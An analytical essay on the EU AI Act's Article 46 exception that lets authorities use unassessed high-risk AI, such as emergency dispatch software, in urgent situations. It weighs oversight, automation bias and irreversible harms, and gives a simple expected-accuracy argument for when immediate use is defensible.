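High-risk AI systems normally have to go through a conformity assessment, which checks whether they meet the EU AI Act's requirements. *Article 46* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets a national supervisory authority allow a specific system into use while the assessment is still under way, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life, health or public security.

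In an urgent situation, police and civil protection authorities can start using the system without even that permission, but only for an exceptional matter of public security or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must then request authorisation "without undue delay", during or after the use. If the supervisory authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard everything the system produced.

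The exception has applied since August 2026, but the main duties for emergency-call software begin in December 2027. Dispatch centres have little need for the exception before then, so it will not be properly tested until the first large disaster after that date.

Before approving a system under Article 46, the supervisory authority must still conclude that it meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight under Article 14. During the first hours or days of a disaster, though, the people using the software may be the only ones checking it, so the law depends heavily on their judgement. They are less able to judge well if they are tired, rushed or new to the software, or if the disaster has damaged its data.

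Refusing permission afterwards would not undo much of the harm. An authority cannot reverse an arrest by deleting the list of suspects, or get an ambulance to a patient who needed it an hour ago. People may also keep making the software's mistakes after they stop using it, as participants did in Vicente and Matute's experiments. If officials took the order to discard all outputs literally, they could destroy the records that investigators need to find out whom the system harmed.

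Jovchevski and colleagues also raise a serious moral objection. They argue that it is worse for a person to defer to a machine against the evidence than for an autonomous machine to make the same fatal error, because the person is there to consider the reasons in the particular case, and the system's general reliability is only a reason about the system. I think this goes too far for urgent decisions, because a system's record may be the best evidence a dispatcher has about the patient on the line. They do accept following the system's advice after thinking critically about it. They also say that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias, which suggests that the managers who set the workload may be responsible.

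The case for the exception is that waiting can also kill people. The realistic alternative to unassessed software in a disaster may be an exhausted team with far more calls than it can answer. Suppose such a team ranks 70% of urgent cases correctly by itself. A new system would raise this to 85% if it works and lower it to 55% if it does not. If *q* is the chance that it works, using it immediately is better when

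$$0.85q + 0.55(1 - q) > 0.70$$

which means when *q* is above 50%. If careful checking could limit the damage from a bad system, so that accuracy fell only to 65%, a 25% chance would be enough. Better human checking thus makes urgent use easier to defend. An authority that expects its staff to have no time for checking should demand stronger evidence that the software works before it switches it on.

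The exception may also reduce scrutiny less than it seems to. According to the 2026 regulation, biometric systems are currently the only listed uses for which the law involves outside assessment bodies, so the assessment skipped for emergency-call software would normally not have involved one. Under Article 46, a public authority has to examine the system's compliance, even if it does so late. Other EU countries and the Commission then have 15 days to object to the authorisation.

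The exception seems justified for needs that nobody could have foreseen, such as mapping an area after an earthquake has changed it. It is harder to justify for software that a service could have assessed earlier. A region that floods every few years can test its triage system, train its staff using examples of the system's errors and decide who will review what before the next flood. Even in a sudden emergency, a dispatch centre could spend an hour running new software on last month's recorded calls before anyone relies on it. Those calls would differ from the ones made during the disaster, but software that fails on them is unlikely to cope with the emergency.
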